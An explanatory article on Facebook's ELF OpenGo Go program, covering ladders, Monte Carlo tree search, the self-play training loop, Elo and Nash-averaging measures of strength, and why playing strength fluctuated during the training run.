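# ELF OpenGo's training analysis: ladders, fluctuating strength and the stability of superhuman Go programs

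## Ladders, and how a program teaches itself Go

ELF OpenGo is a computer program that plays the board game Go. Facebook AI Research built it in 2018 by reconstructing AlphaZero, DeepMind's method for training programs to play Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone. DeepMind had not released its code or trained networks. Facebook released its own, along with millions of practice games. The paper *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) analyses one full training run.

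An early version of the program won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. Yet the program's strength rose and fell from one saved copy to the next, and it never fully mastered the ladder, a tactic beginners learn in their first lessons. To see why these findings are strange, a reader needs to know a few rules of Go and roughly how such a program trains.

### Stones, liberties and the ladder

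Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Black goes first. Stones never move once placed, but they can be captured. The empty points next to a stone, along the lines, are its liberties. The Nihon Ki-in, the Japanese Go association, calls them "breathing spaces" in its lessons for beginners. A lone stone has four liberties in the middle of the board, three on the edge and two in a corner. Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a block and share their liberties, while stones that touch only diagonally do not. A block with one liberty left is in atari. If the opponent fills that liberty, the whole block is captured and removed from the board.

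A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. The Tromp-Taylor rules are a compact rule set that suits computers. In the University of Alberta summary of them, each side scores its stones plus the empty points that reach only its own colour, and no move may recreate an earlier position. White usually receives 7.5 extra points, called komi, for going second, and the half point rules out draws.

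A ladder is a chase in which one side threatens capture on every move. All About Go's *Useful Tips*, a page for beginners, traces the name to the stairway that the stones form. Here is one on a board of 7 by 7 lines, with X for Black and O for White:

```
7  . . . . . . .
6  . . . . . . .
5  . . . . . . .
4  . . . . . . .
3  . X O . . . .
2  . . X X . . .
1  . . . . . . .
   A B C D E F G
```

The white stone at C3 has two liberties, C4 and D3. Black plays C4, which is atari. White's only escape is to extend to D3, which gives the two stones liberties at D4 and E3. Black plays E3, which is atari again. White extends to D4 and again has two liberties, D5 and E4. Black plays D5, White E4, Black F4 and White E5. The moves continue in a staircase towards the top right, with Black E6, White F5, Black G5, White F6, Black F7 and White G6.

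```
7  . . . . . X *
6  . . . . X O O
5  . . . X O O X
4  . . X O O X .
3  . X O O X . .
2  . . X X . . .
1  . . . . . . .
   A B C D E F G
```

White has reached the edge of the board. The last extension gained only one liberty, the corner point marked with a star, and it is Black's turn. Black plays there and captures eight stones, whereas White would have lost only one by giving up at the start.

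Now put a white stone at F6 before the chase begins (marked # below) and play the same moves. After White's extension to F5 the board looks like this:

```
7  . . . . . . .
6  . . . . X # .
5  . . . X O O .
4  . . X O O X .
3  . X O O X . .
2  . . X X . . .
1  . . . . . . .
   A B C D E F G
```

The running stones have joined the stone at F6, which is a ladder breaker. The block now has three liberties, at G5, G6 and F7, so Black can no longer give atari. Black is also left with thin, separate stones, and a white move at C5, D6 or F3 would put two of them in atari at once. Black cannot fix all these weaknesses with one move. A mistake about a ladder therefore badly hurts whichever side makes it, and the damage grows with each step of the chase.

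The same ladder on a full board would run for 63 moves and end with the capture of 32 stones. That sounds like a feat of calculation, and it isn't one. White has a single escape at each turn, Black has a single reply that keeps the chase going, and after every four moves the shape is the same as before, one step further along the diagonal. A beginner who has seen this once stops calculating moves and runs a finger along the diagonal to see whether a stone lies in the way. (Stones beside the path can matter too, and experts set traps with them, but the simple case covers a great deal.)

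The tactic is awkward because nothing near the start of the chase settles the outcome. The two boards above are identical around C3, but an extra white stone a dozen lines away turns Black's best move into a blunder. Tian and colleagues note that a ladder's value commonly depends on stones far from its start, and they suspect that their network's design is poorly suited to such distant effects.

### Policy, value and search

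DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way before AlphaZero. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes the program's two parts, a neural network and a search. ELF OpenGo has the same two parts.

The network is a large adjustable function. Its input is the arrangement of stones now and on the seven previous turns, plus the colour of the player to move. The input includes no count of liberties and no information about ladders. The network computes two outputs, a policy and a value. The policy is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each intersection and one for passing, that rate how promising each move looks. The value is a number between −1 and 1 that estimates how likely the player to move is to win; 0.2 corresponds to a 60% chance.

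The policy plays decent Go on its own, but Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) makes it much stronger by looking ahead. The search grows a tree of possible continuations from the current position, adding one position at a time. Each such step is a rollout (also called a simulation, playout or visit). In a rollout, the search starts at the top of the tree and picks moves for each player in turn until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. It adds this position and runs the network on it once. The policy output becomes the starting probabilities for the moves from there. The value output updates the running average of every move along the path, with the sign set for the player who made that move.

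How the search picks a move at each fork is the heart of the method. It takes the move a with the highest score under a rule known as PUCT:

```
score(a) = Q(a) + c_puct × P(a) × √(N_total) / (1 + N(a))
```

Q(a) is the average value of the positions explored beneath move a. P(a) is the probability that the policy gave to a. N(a) is the number of rollouts that have gone through a, and N_total is the number through all the moves from the same position. The second half of the formula is a bonus for exploring. It is large for moves with a high P(a), shrinks as a move is visited more, and grows slowly while the search chooses other moves. Q eventually dominates, but this may take a very large number of rollouts.

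The constant c_puct sets the weight of that bonus. If it is too low, Tian and colleagues explain, the search explores too little and settles on the moves that looked best early on. If it is too high, the search spreads its rollouts over many moves and looks less far ahead along each.

Numbers show how a good move can go missing. Suppose there are just two moves to choose from. The policy gives move A a probability of 0.999 and move B 0.001, yet B is the better one, say the start of a ladder that works. The search has spent 1,600 rollouts on A, with an average value of 0.20, and none on B. AlphaGo Zero starts an unvisited move at Q = 0. With c_puct at 1.5, which is ELF OpenGo's setting, the scores are:

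```
A:  0.20 + 1.5 × 0.999 × 40 / 1,601  ≈  0.237
B:  0.00 + 1.5 × 0.001 × 40 / 1      =  0.060
```

The search picks A again. If A's average stays the same, the search first visits B after about 19,700 rollouts, but the programs discussed here used only 800 to 1,600 per move in training. If the policy had given B a probability of 0.05, the first visit would have come after about 35 rollouts.

One visit may not be enough either. The benefit of a ladder appears dozens of moves later, so the network may well rate the position just after B as poor, say at −0.3. That rating becomes B's average, and at a probability of 0.05 the search does not return to B until it has made roughly 250 rollouts. At 0.001 it would take about 450,000. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the paper on a later program named KataGo, Wu (2020) reports that in informal tests a good but unlikely move could get a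 bad first evaluation, and the search would then leave it alone.

Training partly remedies this by mixing random noise into the policy, but only at the top of the tree. The noise has a weight of 25% and falls mostly on a small share of the legal moves, different ones each time. If a fifth of it lands on B, B's probability rises from 0.001 to about 0.05, and the search will at least consider it. The noise helps with the first move of a ladder but not with an unlikely move further down the tree.

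After the last rollout, the program chooses its move by the visit counts. For the first 30 turns of AlphaGo Zero's practice games, it picks a move at random, with probability proportional to the move's visits, so that the games differ. After that, it plays the most visited move.

### The training loop

The network starts with random parameters, so its first moves are random, and it trains on no human games. Silver and colleagues list what the program is given: the rules, the scoring method, an input shaped like the board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position makes no difference to the game. It has to learn everything else from self-play, a cycle of three parts that run at the same time.

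Self-play workers on many machines play complete games of the latest network against itself, using the search for both sides. For every position they record how the search divided its visits among the moves, and at the end of each game they record who won.

The records go into a replay buffer, a fixed-size store in which new games replace the oldest. AlphaGo Zero's buffer held 500,000 games. Because the network keeps changing, the buffer holds games from many successive versions. Tian and colleagues report that theirs typically held games from more than 25.

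A training worker draws positions at random from the buffer in groups called minibatches (2,048 positions each in both AlphaGo Zero and ELF OpenGo) and adjusts the network slightly after each group. Every 1,000 minibatches, it saves a copy of the network, called a checkpoint. The self-play workers load the checkpoint, and the cycle continues with a network that is ideally a little better.

In AlphaGo Zero, each new checkpoint played 400 games against the best one so far and took over self-play only if it won more than 55% of them. AlphaZero, introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), dropped this match. It has one network, which training updates continually, and the newest version generates the self-play games whether or not it is stronger than the last. The main ELF OpenGo run worked the same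 way. Dropping the match saves a great deal of computing, but it also removes the only step that would have stopped a weaker checkpoint from generating training data for its successors.

Each adjustment of the network aims to reduce a single number, the loss. For one position it is:

```
loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) × log p(a) + c × ‖θ‖²
```

The term (z − v)² trains the network's value estimate, v, to match the game's result, z, which is 1 if the player to move won and −1 if that player lost. An estimate of 0.6 gives a squared error of 0.16 after a win and 2.56 after a loss. The signal is coarse because, as Wu points out, a whole game yields a single noisy result. A position where someone misread a ladder therefore gets the same label as every quiet position in that game with the same player to move.

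The middle term trains the policy. π(a) is the share of visits that the search gave to move a, p(a) is the network's own probability for that move, and the sum runs over all moves. The term is smallest when p matches π. If the search gave 80% of its visits to one move and 20% to another while the network gave each 50%, the term is 0.69, and it falls to 0.50 once the network matches the search. In effect, the network learns to predict the result of the search without searching. The next search then starts from better predictions and can look further ahead, and most of the improvement comes from repeating this cycle.

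The last term penalises large parameters, which makes the network less likely to fit chance patterns in the games in the buffer. Here θ stands for all the network's parameters, and c is a small constant (0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero).

In the worked example, move B got no visits, so its share π(B) is zero, and the policy term pushes its probability below the 0.001 it had already. The next search is then even less likely to try it. A blind spot can therefore reinforce itself. The noise, the variety of the games and what the network learns from similar positions all work against this, but none of them guarantees that the program will discover a given tactic soon. Silver and colleagues were surprised to find that AlphaGo Zero understood ladders much later than other basic tactics.

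### Measuring strength in Elo points

The loss is a poor guide to strength. Both of its targets, the search's visit counts and the winners of the games, come from the network's own play and shift as that play changes. A network could match its own search closely and still be a mediocre player. Researchers have to make a checkpoint play games to measure its strength, and they usually report the results on the Elo scale, originally a rating system for chess players.

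Elo ratings turn a difference in points into an expected win rate. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then:

```
P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))
```

Read backwards, a win rate p corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)) points. A win rate of 60% is a lead of about 70 points, and one of 90% about 382. The scale stretches towards the top: 99% is nearly 800. (The AlphaGo Zero paper prints the formula with the number e where the 10 stands, which would make a lead of 200 points worth 62%. That must be a slip, because Silver and colleagues themselves equate 200 points with 75%, and base 10 gives 76%.)

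Some of any measured difference in strength is luck. In a 400-game match between equal players, the win rate typically differs from 50% by about 2.5 percentage points, or 17 Elo points. Silver and colleagues set AlphaGo Zero's threshold for promoting a checkpoint at a 55% win rate, or 35 Elo points, about twice that typical deviation, to avoid promoting one on noise alone.

Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and only among players connected by a chain of games. The formula also assumes that strength is a single quantity, so rating differences add. If A leads B by 70 points and B leads C by 70, then A leads C by 140 and should win 69% of their games, even if the two have never met. Real results don't always fit this assumption. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. No set of ratings can reproduce those results, and the best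 fit gives all three players the same rating. Checkpoints from one training run can also form such a cycle, for instance when a newer one has learned to beat the one just before it but forgotten how to handle something that an older one still plays.

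## From AlphaGo Zero to Facebook's two models, 2017 to 2019

DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. After three days of training, it beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, by 100 games to 0. A larger network trained for 40 days and overtook AlphaGo Master, which had beaten the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie. In DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) describe a cycle in which every round makes the program a little stronger.

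Researchers had reason to expect less steady progress. Successive versions of a self-play program can cycle instead of steadily improving, and neural networks are prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material overwrites what they learned earlier. According to *Learning to Play* (2020), Plaat's textbook on self-play, the AlphaGo Zero team reported smooth progress with neither problem.

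The 400-game match before each promotion helped keep AlphaGo Zero's progress smooth, because each new champion had just beaten the old one. AlphaZero had no such match. In the AlphaZero preprint of December 2017, Silver and colleagues rated successive versions in a tournament at one second per move, with AlphaGo Lee as an outside reference. AlphaZero overtook AlphaGo Lee after eight hours of training, and after its full 34-hour run it beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40. Silver and colleagues did not discuss whether AlphaZero's strength dipped during training.

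The AlphaGo Zero paper reports in a single sentence that the program learned ladders late in training. That sentence uses their Japanese name, shicho. The paper includes no ladder test and no curve showing when the program learned them.

The Economist's *The latest AI can work things out without being taught* attributes AlphaGo Zero's delay in learning ladders to an inability to extrapolate. According to the article, novices see the repeating pattern and extend it, whereas AlphaGo Zero tries new moves semi-randomly. This explanation is too strong, because a program that could not generalise from one position to another would be hopeless at Go, where almost every game soon reaches a position nobody has seen before. The puzzle is why AlphaGo Zero was so slow to generalise about ladders when it generalised well almost everywhere else.

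### Missing checkpoints and missing settings

Researchers outside DeepMind could learn little beyond what either report said. DeepMind offered AlphaGo Zero games for download, but researchers would have needed the checkpoints to find out whether the program's strength dipped or when it learned ladders. Repeating the training was hardly an option, because AlphaZero's self-play ran on 5,000 TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks, and its training on another 64. Tian and colleagues describe computing on this scale as out of reach for most researchers.

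Tian and colleagues also could not find a value in DeepMind's papers for c_puct, the constant that sets how widely the search explores. The AlphaZero preprint mentions only that DeepMind tuned AlphaGo Zero's search settings automatically and reused them for AlphaZero. Plaat puts the constant at around 4 to 5, far above the 1.5 Facebook chose.

The papers also did not give the virtual loss constant. A fast search runs several rollouts at once. Virtual loss keeps them from all following the same line by temporarily counting the moves in each unfinished rollout as leading to a loss.

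After the first 30 turns of a self-play game, AlphaGo Zero always plays the most visited move. The papers also leave open whether the policy then trains towards that move alone or towards the search's full distribution of visits. If the search gave a ladder move 10% of its visits and another move the rest, a network trained towards the full distribution would learn to give the ladder move a probability of 10%, while one trained towards only the most visited move would learn to give it zero. Facebook used the full distribution throughout.

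Plaat notes that even where DeepMind published a value, the reasoning behind it is not always clear, and groups that tried to reproduce AlphaGo Zero spent much of their time on tuning. A replication would have to fill the gaps by trial and error, but it would also produce checkpoints that anyone could examine. Facebook (2019) said it took on the project partly because DeepMind's programs were more an aspirational example than a tool for researchers elsewhere.

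### The prototype and its matches

Facebook began its attempt in early 2018 and released a first model on 2 May. That model, the prototype, is a network of 20 blocks with 224 filters. A block is a pair of layers, and a filter is a small pattern detector that a layer slides across the board. Training took two weeks on 2,000 GPUs, according to Facebook. (GPUs are graphics processors, which also run neural networks well.)

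The prototype's training mixed the methods of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, and the team changed the code during the run. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can reproduce the model, and they give few other details. The prototype is a good fixed opponent for later models, but it has little value as an experiment because nobody can trace its strength to any particular method.

It was certainly strong. Tian and Zitnick (2018), in *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo*, reported 14 wins and no losses against four Korean professionals, all in the world's top 30. By the time of the 2019 paper the record was 20:0. Each of the four played five games:

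| Professional | World rank at the time |
|---|---|
| Kim Ji-seok | 3 |
| Shin Jin-seo | 5 |
| Park Yeonghun | 23 |
| Choi Cheolhan | 30 |

The conditions favoured the human players in some respects. The players had no time limit. Most games lasted three to four hours, and the longest lasted more than six. Facebook paid the players and offered a significant bonus for winning. The program ran on a single GPU, took about 50 seconds per move and did not search during its opponent's turn.

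In those 50 seconds, however, the program made about 80,000 rollouts, 50 times as many as it used for each move in the later training run. The paper's other tests mostly use 1,600 per move, so the program in those tests is considerably weaker than the one the professionals faced.

The 20 straight wins support a lead of roughly 300 Elo points or more over these four players. If a professional had a 14% chance of winning each game, the program would win 20 in a row about one time in 20. The record is enough to call the program superhuman under these conditions, but 20 games cannot show how often it makes a serious mistake.

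Facebook played its match against Leela Zero, then the strongest open-source Go program, twice. Leela Zero is another reconstruction of DeepMind's method, trained on computers lent by volunteers. Facebook's announcement first gave a score of 200:0. A day later, Tian and Zitnick added a correction saying that a flaw in the set-up, which Leela Zero's developers had pointed out, had given Leela Zero less time per move than intended. Facebook replayed the match with 50 seconds per move for both programs and won 198:2.

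The correction changed the score very little, but such a lopsided score gives only a rough estimate of the gap in strength. On the Elo scale, 198:2 is a lead of about 800 points, but one more loss would have made it 727 and one fewer 920. Tian and colleagues later report a longer series of 980 wins and 18 losses, which gives a steadier estimate of about 700 points. Leela Zero's network at the time was also smaller, with 15 blocks and 192 filters.

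### Sudden drops against the professionals

The professionals lost every game, but they found weaknesses. Tian and colleagues plot the program's value estimate through eight of the games, two for each player, with the names removed at the players' request. The curves contain sudden drops, which mean that the earlier estimate was too high, typically because the opponent found a reply that the search had missed or underrated. A fall from 0.6 to 0, for instance, lowers the estimated chance of winning from 80% to 50%.

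Tian and colleagues interpret the drops as signs of various weaknesses, such as ladders. The humans could not keep the advantages they gained. The evidence is suggestive at best because the team selected the eight games. The paper also does not match individual drops to moves, so a reader cannot tell how many drops involved a ladder.

A British 4-dan amateur who posts as Uberdude on the forum Life in 19x19 ran Facebook's networks in Leela Zero's software. Uberdude (2019), in *Elf OpenGo paper released*, describes a position from the fourth professional game in which a slightly retrained prototype's preferred move was to run out a working ladder. Running out a working ladder means extending stones that cannot escape, which is how White lost eight stones instead of one in the first diagram sequence above. The model that Facebook trained from scratch avoided the mistake after a few thousand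 rollouts, although Uberdude suspected that the model might still make it at around 1,600.

Other weaknesses did not involve ladders. In *Analysis of Pro vs Elf with LeelaElf*, Uberdude reviewed another of the games and found that the prototype had overlooked a move along the edge of the board that killed a group of stones.

The same review shows how much the choice of move can depend on the amount of search. The converted network at first missed a good move that ELF OpenGo had played in the game. Uberdude then ran six more searches of 80,000 rollouts on that position. All six eventually chose the move, but one preferred it only after about 18,000 rollouts and another only after about 35,000. Until then, those two searches had given the move a low early value and few further visits, like move B in the worked example above. At 1,600 rollouts, at least those two would have chosen a different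 move.

### The run from scratch

For the analysis in the paper, Facebook trained a new network from random parameters. It has 20 blocks and 256 filters, the same size as DeepMind's smaller AlphaGo Zero network. Training had three stages of 500,000 minibatches each, with learning rates of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. The team stopped and restarted the system each time the learning rate changed. The network trained on about 3 billion positions from some 20 million self-play games.

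The run used 2,000 GPUs for self-play and 8 for training, and took about 16 days. On a single GPU, it would have taken about 88 years. The paper analyses one full run rather than several mainly because a run requires so much computation.

Facebook's GPUs were slower than DeepMind's TPUs. To use each GPU efficiently, the team ran 32 self-play workers on it, so that the network could evaluate positions from many games at once. A single game then took about an hour, while a new checkpoint appeared every 10 to 15 minutes. Workers loaded each new network mid-game and played on, so four or more checkpoints might contribute moves to one game. Tian and colleagues report that they tested the effect of this mixing and found it mild, but they give no figures.

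The table compares the run with DeepMind's, using the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero. "Not given" marks settings that Tian and colleagues could not find in DeepMind's papers.

| | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero (Go) | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts per self-play move | 1,600 | 800 | 1,600 |
| c_puct | not given | not given | 1.5 |
| Virtual loss constant | not given | not given | 1.0 |
| Replay buffer, in games | 500,000 | not given | 500,000 |
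| Positions per minibatch | 2,048 | 4,096 | 2,048 |
| Learning rates | 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 | 0.02, 0.002, 0.0002 | 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 |
| Self-play games | 4.9 million | 21 million | about 20 million |
| New games per minibatch | 7 | 30 | 13 |
| Self-play hardware | not given | 5,000 TPUs | 2,000 GPUs |
| Training hardware | 64 GPUs | 64 TPUs | 8 GPUs |
| Match before promotion | 55% of 400 games | none | none |
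| Duration | 3 days | 34 hours | 16 days |

The AlphaZero preprint lists an additional, higher learning rate of 0.2 at the start. Tian and colleagues took their figures from the 2018 journal version, which also describes a c_puct that changes during the search, but they did not try that variant. The preprint does not give the size of AlphaZero's replay buffer, but it states that all unmentioned settings match AlphaGo Zero's, so 500,000 games was the natural choice for Facebook.

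The row on new games per minibatch is easy to misread, because AlphaZero's minibatches are twice as large as the others'. A better comparison is the number of positions the training drew for each new game, which was about 290 for AlphaGo Zero, 160 for ELF OpenGo and 140 for AlphaZero. When this number is high, the network trains on the same games repeatedly and may start to memorise them. By this measure Facebook's run was close to AlphaZero's, despite the slower hardware.

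ELF OpenGo is thus similar to AlphaZero but not identical. It updates its network continuously, as AlphaZero does, but uses AlphaGo Zero's learning rates, minibatch size and number of rollouts, and Facebook's own values for the rest. If its behaviour differs from what DeepMind reported, the cause could be any of these differences, chance, or how closely each team examined its program.

Tian and colleagues picked the final model by playing checkpoints against each other, and put it at about 150 Elo points above the prototype. They report no games between the final model and professionals. They infer that the run reached superhuman strength after nine days from the prototype's wins against the professionals and the new network's catching up with the prototype. This inference is reasonable for overall strength but less secure for particular weaknesses, because a network can beat the prototype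 in most games and still have blind spots of its own that a human might find.

### What Facebook released

Facebook published the new model in February 2019, and its naming has caused some confusion. PyTorch's *Releases*, the download page for the project's code, lists three models:

- v0 is the prototype of April 2018. According to the release notes that Uberdude quotes, it played all but the first two of the published professional games.
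- v1 is v0 after roughly 250,000 further minibatches at a learning rate of 0.0001. This is the retrained prototype that wanted to run out the working ladder.
- v2 is an entirely new network with 20 blocks and 256 filters, the final model of the run from scratch.

Despite the consecutive version numbers, v2 took nothing from v0 or v1 except the experience of the people who trained them. When Tian and colleagues compare the run with "the prototype", they mean v0.

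Facebook's researchers call ELF OpenGo the strongest open-source Go program of its time on equal hardware. Within days of the release, volunteers tested v2 against a recent Leela Zero network. A post in *Elf OpenGo paper released* reports that v2 won 34 games and lost 60, which put it about 100 Elo points behind. This does not refute the claim, because the test gave both programs equal rollouts per move rather than equal hardware and time, and Leela Zero's 40-block network probably needed more than twice as long for each rollout.

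The rest of the release was partly for Go players. It included a Windows version of the program and an analysis of how often players in 87,000 professional games from 1700 to 2018 chose the move ELF OpenGo recommends. Agreement rose over the centuries and jumped in 2016, the year of AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, though Facebook cautions that the jump may have other causes. An official of the Korea Baduk Association (baduk is Korean for Go) said almost every competitive professional in Korea had been using the program to study games.

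The record of the training run was the valuable part for researchers. Facebook's *FAIR open-sources new ELF OpenGo data set, research, and insights* lists all 20 million self-play games and 1,500 intermediate models, roughly one for every 1,000 minibatches. Tian and colleagues also released the ladder positions they used for testing and the logs of the matches against humans and other programs. Anyone with a single GPU could now play checkpoints from different days of training against each other, which DeepMind had never made possible. But all the checkpoints come from one run, so researchers cannot use them to tell how much would have changed if Facebook had started again from different random parameters.

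## How playing strength rose and fell during training

Facebook used three measures to track playing strength during its training run from scratch. All three rise over the 1.5 million minibatches, but some rise more steadily than others, and one shows a decline that another does not.

| Measure | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play Elo | the previous model in a series | an almost steady rise |
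| Nash averaging | a weighted mixture of models from the whole run | a rise, with a decline between 300,000 and 400,000 minibatches |
| Win rate | the prototype and two weaker versions of it | a rise with large swings, to 50% against the prototype after about 1 million minibatches and 60% at the end |

### A chain of Elo ratings

Tian and colleagues calculated self-play Elo by taking a checkpoint every 25,000 minibatches, playing each one against the one before it, converting the win rates into Elo differences and adding these up. They then repeated this with a checkpoint every 50,000 minibatches. A rating calculated this way rises whenever a checkpoint beats its immediate predecessor, regardless of how it does against older ones.

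Ratings can rise this way without any gain in strength, as in a circle of three models like the one described earlier. Suppose a training run produces model A, then B, then C, and then a fourth model that plays exactly like A. B beats A in 60% of games, C beats B in 60%, and A beats C in 60%. Each new model is rated about 70 points above the one before it, so the fourth is rated 211 points above A, although the two play identically. Ten laps of the circle would add more than 2,100 points.

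Ratings can inflate even when a training run does not go in circles. Suppose each checkpoint wins 60% of its games against the one 25,000 minibatches older, and also 60% against the one 50,000 minibatches older. A chain of ratings built from the shorter steps then rises 141 points per 50,000 minibatches, while a chain built from the longer steps rises 70. If rating differences added up as Elo assumes, the win rate over the longer gap would be 69% and the two chains would agree. In Facebook's run, the chain with more links climbed higher, and Tian and colleagues regard both chains as inflated.

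Part of the disagreement may arise because large leads are hard to measure. A program that starts from random moves improves so fast at first that a checkpoint may win every test game against one 50,000 minibatches older. A lead of 1,000 points corresponds to about three losses in 1,000 games, which is hard to distinguish from a lead of 2,000 in a match of a hundred games. Two steps of 500 points, with win rates of about 95%, are much easier to measure. In that phase the denser chain would climb higher because it is more accurate. Tian and colleagues do not separate the two effects.

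### Nash averaging

The second measure uses the results of every pairing. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, introduced it under the name Nash averaging. All the models play each other, and every win rate becomes a log-odds:

```
L(i, j) = ln( P(i beats j) / P(j beats i) )
```

A win rate of 60% gives 0.41, 50% gives 0 and 40% gives −0.41. Multiplying by 174 converts the figure into Elo points.

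Now imagine two players who each pick a model without seeing the other's choice. They may pick at random, with any mixture of probabilities they like. The first player's payoff is the log-odds of the first model against the second, and the second player's payoff is the same number with the opposite sign. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing mixture. There may be several equilibria, and Balduzzi and colleagues take the one that spreads its probabilities most evenly. A model's rating is its average log-odds against that mixture, where q(j) is the probability of model j:

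```
rating(i) = Σ q(j) × L(i, j)
```

For the three models in the circle, the log-odds are:

```
            vs A     vs B     vs C
A            0      −0.41    +0.41
B          +0.41      0      −0.41
C          −0.41    +0.41      0
```

The equilibrium gives each model a probability of one third, because an opponent could exploit any other mixture. Every row then averages to zero, so all three models have the same rating. Adding a copy of A splits A's third between the two and leaves the ratings unchanged. This is useful in a single training run, where neighbouring checkpoints can be near copies of each other. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) still lists Nash averaging among current methods and gives its invariance to clones as a strength.

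No model can have a rating above zero. The imaginary game is the same for both players, and one player's gain is the other's loss, so each expects exactly zero in equilibrium. If a model had a positive rating against the mixture, a player could expect more than zero by switching to it, so the mixture would not be an equilibrium. Every model with a share in the mixture therefore rates exactly zero, and the rest rate zero or below. During a training run, the rating curve climbs towards a ceiling of zero. It can show how far an early checkpoint falls short of the best ones, but it cannot rank the models in the mixture.

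Facebook applied the method to a full tournament among the checkpoints it had saved every 50,000 minibatches. The tournament ratings fell between 300,000 and 400,000 minibatches, a decline that the chained Elo ratings did not show.

The Nash and Elo curves have different shapes, so either the results did not fit the Elo formula or noise in the test games distorted them. If the results had fitted the formula, the equilibrium would have put all its weight on the strongest checkpoint. Each checkpoint's Nash rating would then have been its Elo rating minus the strongest checkpoint's, which would have given the two curves the same shape.

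It is tempting to conclude that the run had gone around a circle, but a dip in a Nash rating does not prove that. A checkpoint that became worse against everyone would also dip. Even a dip that the chain misses needs no cycle. Call the checkpoints at 300,000 and 400,000 minibatches X and Y, and let Z be a much later one. Suppose these are the win rates:

- Y beats X in 52% of games.
- Z beats X in 90%.
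- Z beats Y in 95%.

Z beats both X and Y, and Y beats X, so the results are not circular. In a direct match, Y is 14 points ahead of X. However, the equilibrium mixture consists of Z alone, and against Z the ratings are −2.20 for X and −2.94 for Y, which puts Y about 130 Elo points behind X. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) prove in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* that ordinary Elo ratings can fail in a similar way. If A narrowly beats both B and C, but B beats C by a wide margin, B can get the highest Elo rating.

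Nash averaging also has weaknesses. When one checkpoint beats all the others, every rating depends only on results against that checkpoint. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) makes a related criticism, that the method may rate agents on just a few tasks when data on many are available. Log-odds are also infinite when one side wins every game, as a late checkpoint may well do against an early one. Calculating ratings then requires a convention for shutouts, and Tian and colleagues do not give theirs.

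The equilibrium can also change abruptly. In an example from Balduzzi and colleagues, the first of three models beats the second in 82% of games, the second beats the third in 82%, and the first and third are almost exactly even. If the first scores just under 50% against the third, each model beats one of the others and loses to the other, and all three are rated zero. If the first scores just over 50%, it beats both others, and the second model's rating drops by 260 Elo points. A few lucky games between two models could therefore change the rating of a model that did not play in them.

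The probabilities in the mixture would have helped to interpret the decline, but Tian and colleagues plot only the ratings. *α-Rank* (2019) used such probabilities to examine an AlphaZero chess run, computing the same kind of equilibrium at each point over all the checkpoints so far. Only the latest checkpoints had any weight, so strength was generally still rising. Smaller reversals can occur within such a run. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024), a survey, reports a ranking of 56 AlphaZero chess checkpoints by a related method, in which one from 86.4% of the way through training came fifth, ahead of several later ones.

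### Win rates against the prototype

For the third measure, Facebook had its checkpoints play against the prototype and two weaker versions of it, prototype-α and prototype-β. Prototype-α is roughly as strong as an advanced amateur, and prototype-β is roughly as strong as a typical professional.

Results against all three improved over the run but fluctuated widely. Tian and colleagues call the variance significant but don't quantify it. They also judge from these curves that 250,000 minibatches at each learning rate, instead of 500,000, could have produced a similar result.

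The swings in playing strength did not shrink when the learning rate fell, which surprised the researchers. The learning rate sets the size of each update, so after a tenfold cut, 1,000 minibatches change the network much less. One would therefore expect successive checkpoints to play more alike and their results to vary less.

Facebook then continued training to 2 million minibatches, cutting the learning rate tenfold again to 0.00001. Strength barely improved, and training became unstable. Tian and colleagues suggest that the self-play games had become too similar. The replay buffer holds games from a few dozen successive checkpoints. At a very low learning rate those checkpoints are nearly identical, so their games may cover a narrow range of positions, and the network may adapt too closely to them. The network might also have reached the limit of what it could learn, in which case its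 games would stop changing too. They add that a larger buffer might restore stability, but they do not report testing this. Their explanation is plausible, but it fits this extra training better than the main run, where the swings were already large at the highest learning rate.

### Agreement with human players

Facebook also measured how often the network predicted professionals' moves in 1,000 games from 2011 to 2015. Agreement reached about 46% after roughly 125,000 minibatches, a twelfth of the way through the run, and then levelled off, although the network was still far from its final strength. Agreement with professionals is therefore a poor measure of strength after that point, and Tian and colleagues suggest that the later gains may not come from better predictions of human moves.

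Facebook goes further in its announcement, saying ELF OpenGo provides more verification that many professional moves are suboptimal. The plateau is weak evidence for that, because many positions offer several moves of about equal value, and two perfect players could often disagree without either making a mistake.

Tian and colleagues used the same kind of count to test which parts of the game the network learned first. They expected it to learn the endgame before the opening, because a random network learns nothing useful from its own search except in the last few moves, where the search can reach the end of the game and determine the winner. Knowledge should then spread backwards through the middle of the game to the opening.

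Tian and colleagues divided games into moves 1–60, 61–120 and 121–180 and measured how often the network agreed with the prototype on self-play games and with professionals on human games. Agreement on the two later groups improved at nearly the same rate. Agreement on the first 60 moves lagged, which they attribute to some early overfitting from which the network recovered. They call the trend weak. The test is also rough, because many games run past move 200 and moves 121–180 are often still part of the middle game.

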